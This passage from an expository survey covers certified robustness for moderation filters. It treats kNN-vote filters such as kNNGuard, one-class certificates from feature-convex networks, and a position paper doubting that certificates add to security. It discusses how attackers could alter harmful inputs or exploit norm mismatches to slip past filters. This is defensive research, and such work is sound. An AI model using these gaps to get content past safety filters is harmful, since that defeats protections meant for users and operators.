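A vote is less stable because allowed examples count as well. In a vote of three, an input with blocked examples at distances 0.4 and 0.7 and allowed ones at 1.0 and 1.2 is blocked, and its label stays the same if its embedding moves by up to 0.25. Adding an allowed example at 0.5 reduces this margin to 0.15. Adding another at 0.6 gives allowed examples two of the three votes, so the filter lets the unchanged input through.

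In kNNGuard, even adding a rejected example to the bank could in principle let through a prompt that was previously blocked. The filter standardises every vector with the bank's mean and standard deviation, so any change to the bank moves all the embeddings, including that of the new prompt. Changing the bank also changes the weights of the layers. Ronchetti tested one such update by replacing half of the short examples with long ones. The combined score's ROC-AUC on the same short prompts fell from 0.810 to 0.791 with one language model and from 0.746 to 0.700 with the other.

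Rechecking certified inputs after adding an example to an ordinary lookup takes little computation, because the operator only has to measure each input's distance to the new example.

### Certificates for the blocked class only

Attackers usually want to get harmful content past a filter rather than get harmless content blocked. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023), Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues therefore certify only one class, which for a moderation filter would be the blocked one. Giving up guarantees on the other class lets them compute the certified radius in a single short calculation.

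Their classifier first applies a simple feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant L. A network g then computes a score, and the classifier blocks the input if the score is positive. The network is built to be *convex*, which means that its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. Let s be the score of the input and G the norm of the gradient of g at that point. Moving the features by a distance t can lower the score by at most G·t, so the certified radius is

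**s/(L·G).**

For example, a filter with g(z) = z² − 1 blocks every number above 1 or below −1. At z = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so with φ(z) = z the certified radius is 8/6 ≈ 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2. The slope is enough for a certificate because g is convex, and a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. The derivative of an ordinary network gives no such guarantee. A convex function can rise above its tangent plane, however, so the method gives no radius for allowed inputs. At z = 0, for instance, the slope is zero, but any move of more than 1 leads to a block.

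The formula works for several norms, with the gradient measured in a matching norm. In the experiments, the formula took less than 3 milliseconds per input, while randomized smoothing took between 2 and 115 seconds. The classifier was 99.0% accurate at telling handwritten threes from eights and 97.9% accurate at recognising one family of malware. On photographs of cats and dogs it was 68.0% accurate, while the most accurate certified method in the comparison reached 76.1%. Because a filter that blocks everything would have an infinite radius, Pfrommer and colleagues set the threshold so that both classes had equal accuracy on unaltered inputs.

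The malware radii were about 100 times as large as those from smoothing. They used the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a radius of r covers arbitrary changes to up to r bytes of the file. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that this is unlikely to have immediate practical impact, because just reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes.

The method doesn't solve the encoder problem. If φ were a transformer, the formula would still need its Lipschitz constant.

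### The dispute over the security value of certificates

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make models secure and may harm security. One of their main objections is that a certificate can't show whether an input has already been attacked. If someone alters a harmful message to get past the filter, the altered message may receive a certificate for the wrong label. Papers avoid this problem because they test on data with known labels, but a filter doesn't know the true label of a new upload. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable, actionable information.

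An attacker doesn't have to use the norm that the certificate covers. In d dimensions, an l2 radius of r guarantees protection against l-infinity changes only up to r/√d. For a 224×224 colour image, an l2 radius of 0.5 covers changing every pixel value by about 0.0013 on a 0-to-1 scale, or a third of one grey level.

The remaining objections concern how people use certificates. An operator who hears the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections, which Cullen and colleagues call security theatre. Because published certificates may also help attackers, Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to trusted users. They want researchers to compare how much computation different methods need, test on more realistic data and produce code that others can audit. They also note that a radius of 2 means little to an operator who doesn't know how far apart ordinary inputs lie.

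One argument for certification is that stronger attacks have repeatedly defeated heuristic defences, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out. A correct certificate avoids this problem within its radius. Cullen and colleagues accept this. They also agree with the reply that partial protection is better than none, but answer that overconfidence may do more harm than the protection prevents. Whether it does depends on how operators behave, which their paper does not measure.

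The objection about attacked inputs is weaker when a filter matches uploads against a list, because the operator knows that the listed items are prohibited and can certify them in advance. Such a certificate shows that every copy within the radius will match, so it doesn't depend on guessing an upload's true label. The objection still applies to certificates computed for new uploads and to filters meant to catch harmful content that nobody has listed.
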